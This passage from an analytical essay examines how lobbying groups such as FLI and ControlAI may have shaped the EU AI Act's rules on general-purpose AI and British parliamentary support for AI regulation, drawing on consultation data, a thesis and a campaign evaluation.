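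Even if no group had lobbied, lawmakers would eventually have had to deal with the poor fit between general-purpose AI and a law built around intended purposes. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compare trying to include general-purpose AI in the law to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

### Where the trail goes cold

Similar wording does not by itself prove influence. In July 2023, Brakel and Uuk of FLI suggested defining foundation models by their ability to accomplish "a wide range of distinct (downstream) tasks". The final Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". But Parliament's position had used nearly the same phrase a month before FLI's paper, and both versions resemble the definition Stanford researchers gave in 2021 when they introduced the term "foundation model".

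A smaller detail in the definition is stronger evidence of FLI's influence. Parliament's version required a model to have been trained on "broad data at scale". Brakel and Uuk warned that this could exclude models that learn in simulated environments, and the final Act mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example. FLI may have persuaded the negotiators, since a small expert team could win a modest technical point like this, but any competent engineer advising them could also have raised it.

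The drafts are least helpful for the trilogue, when lawmakers settled the most important choices. A note by the Council of the EU says that staff prepared "potential landing zones" on foundation models before the fourth trilogue, without concrete wording. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from two days before the deal, prints changes to an earlier Commission version in bold and still has square brackets around parts of the open-source exemption. The bold type and brackets show what the negotiators were changing and what they had yet to settle, but not who had asked for the wording.

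### What businesses and non-profits wanted

A group deserves more credit for a rule that others opposed than for one that nearly everybody wanted. In 2024, the political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith provided some evidence on this from the Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper, a policy document that preceded the AI Act.

The consultation drew 1,216 contributions. Tallberg and colleagues left out 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. About 40% of the remaining 505 came from businesses and their associations.

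Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They rated six kinds of mandatory requirement on the same scale, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The table gives the average scores the researchers' statistical model predicted for each type of respondent.

| Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
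|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the others and less keen on strict rules. The difference was larger in countries with a stronger AI industry. Technology companies scored 4.06 on mandatory requirements and other businesses scored 4.22, a gap too small to be statistically reliable.

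Even businesses thought mandatory requirements were important, so including them in the Act was hardly a victory over industry. But people can easily agree that human oversight matters before they know who must pay for it. Respondents were not asked whether a model's developer or its customers should carry the duties, the main dispute about general-purpose AI. The study also measured only what respondents wanted, not who influenced the law.

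### Which claims survived

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares papers from the same consultation with the final Act. Lake kept 326 of 440 position papers, dropping those that were too short or not in English. A program searched their sentences for keywords and assigned each match to a theme, such as fundamental rights, innovation or governance. Lake then grouped papers with similar mixes of themes into six clusters and measured how closely each cluster resembled first the White Paper and then the Act.

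The resemblance fell least for the cluster on technical governance, including standards, certification and risk assessment. It fell more for the rights-oriented cluster, and most for the clusters on industry's needs and innovation. Lake concludes that claims stated as workable duties survive better than broad or strategic ones, because a law has to specify who must do what and who checks it. For example, a drafter can turn a request that developers keep documentation for ten years into a clause much more easily than a call for "trustworthy AI".

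This is sensible, but the method may exaggerate the effect. The keywords for the governance theme include "regulation" and "regulatory", and the AI Act uses the phrase "this Regulation" hundreds of times. Unless Lake removed the phrase when cleaning the text, the theme would have grown in almost any EU regulation, regardless of lobbying. The liability theme shrank, but the Commission had put liability into a separate directive, so its absence from the Act does not show that lawmakers found it unworkable.

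Two figures in the thesis are also hard to reconcile. Lake writes that about 9% of sentences counted as expressing a belief, but in an appendix, Lake gives the median paper's share of unmatched sentences as 51%, which would leave nearly half matched. Lake cautions that resemblance does not prove influence and that the clusters were not real alliances. The thesis compares only the White Paper and the final Act, so it cannot show at which stage in between a claim was lost.

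FLI's experience only partly supports Lake's explanation. Clear drafting makes a request easier to adopt, but it doesn't give lawmakers a reason to want it. FLI wrote its requests as draft articles, and lawmakers adopted duties on documentation and risk assessment but rejected an equally specific clause on know-your-customer checks.

### Counting supporters in Britain

In a 2026 evaluation of ControlAI's work in Britain, lgonza and a co-author count the politicians who signed the group's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About three policy advisers won 125 signatures in 16 months, after more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of the politicians who had not already supported the cause signed after a meeting.

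The evaluation compares this with eight other British campaigns and ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed. The ranking depends on who is counted, because ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures. At Westminster it won 93 supporters, about half of them in the House of Lords, or 5.8 a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year, or 7.3 a month. That campaign had well-connected leaders and an issue voters already cared about, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for such a small team.

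Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they recommend more funding for ControlAI. They disclose the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They say it is not yet clear whether the support will lead to legislation. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when the evaluation appeared.
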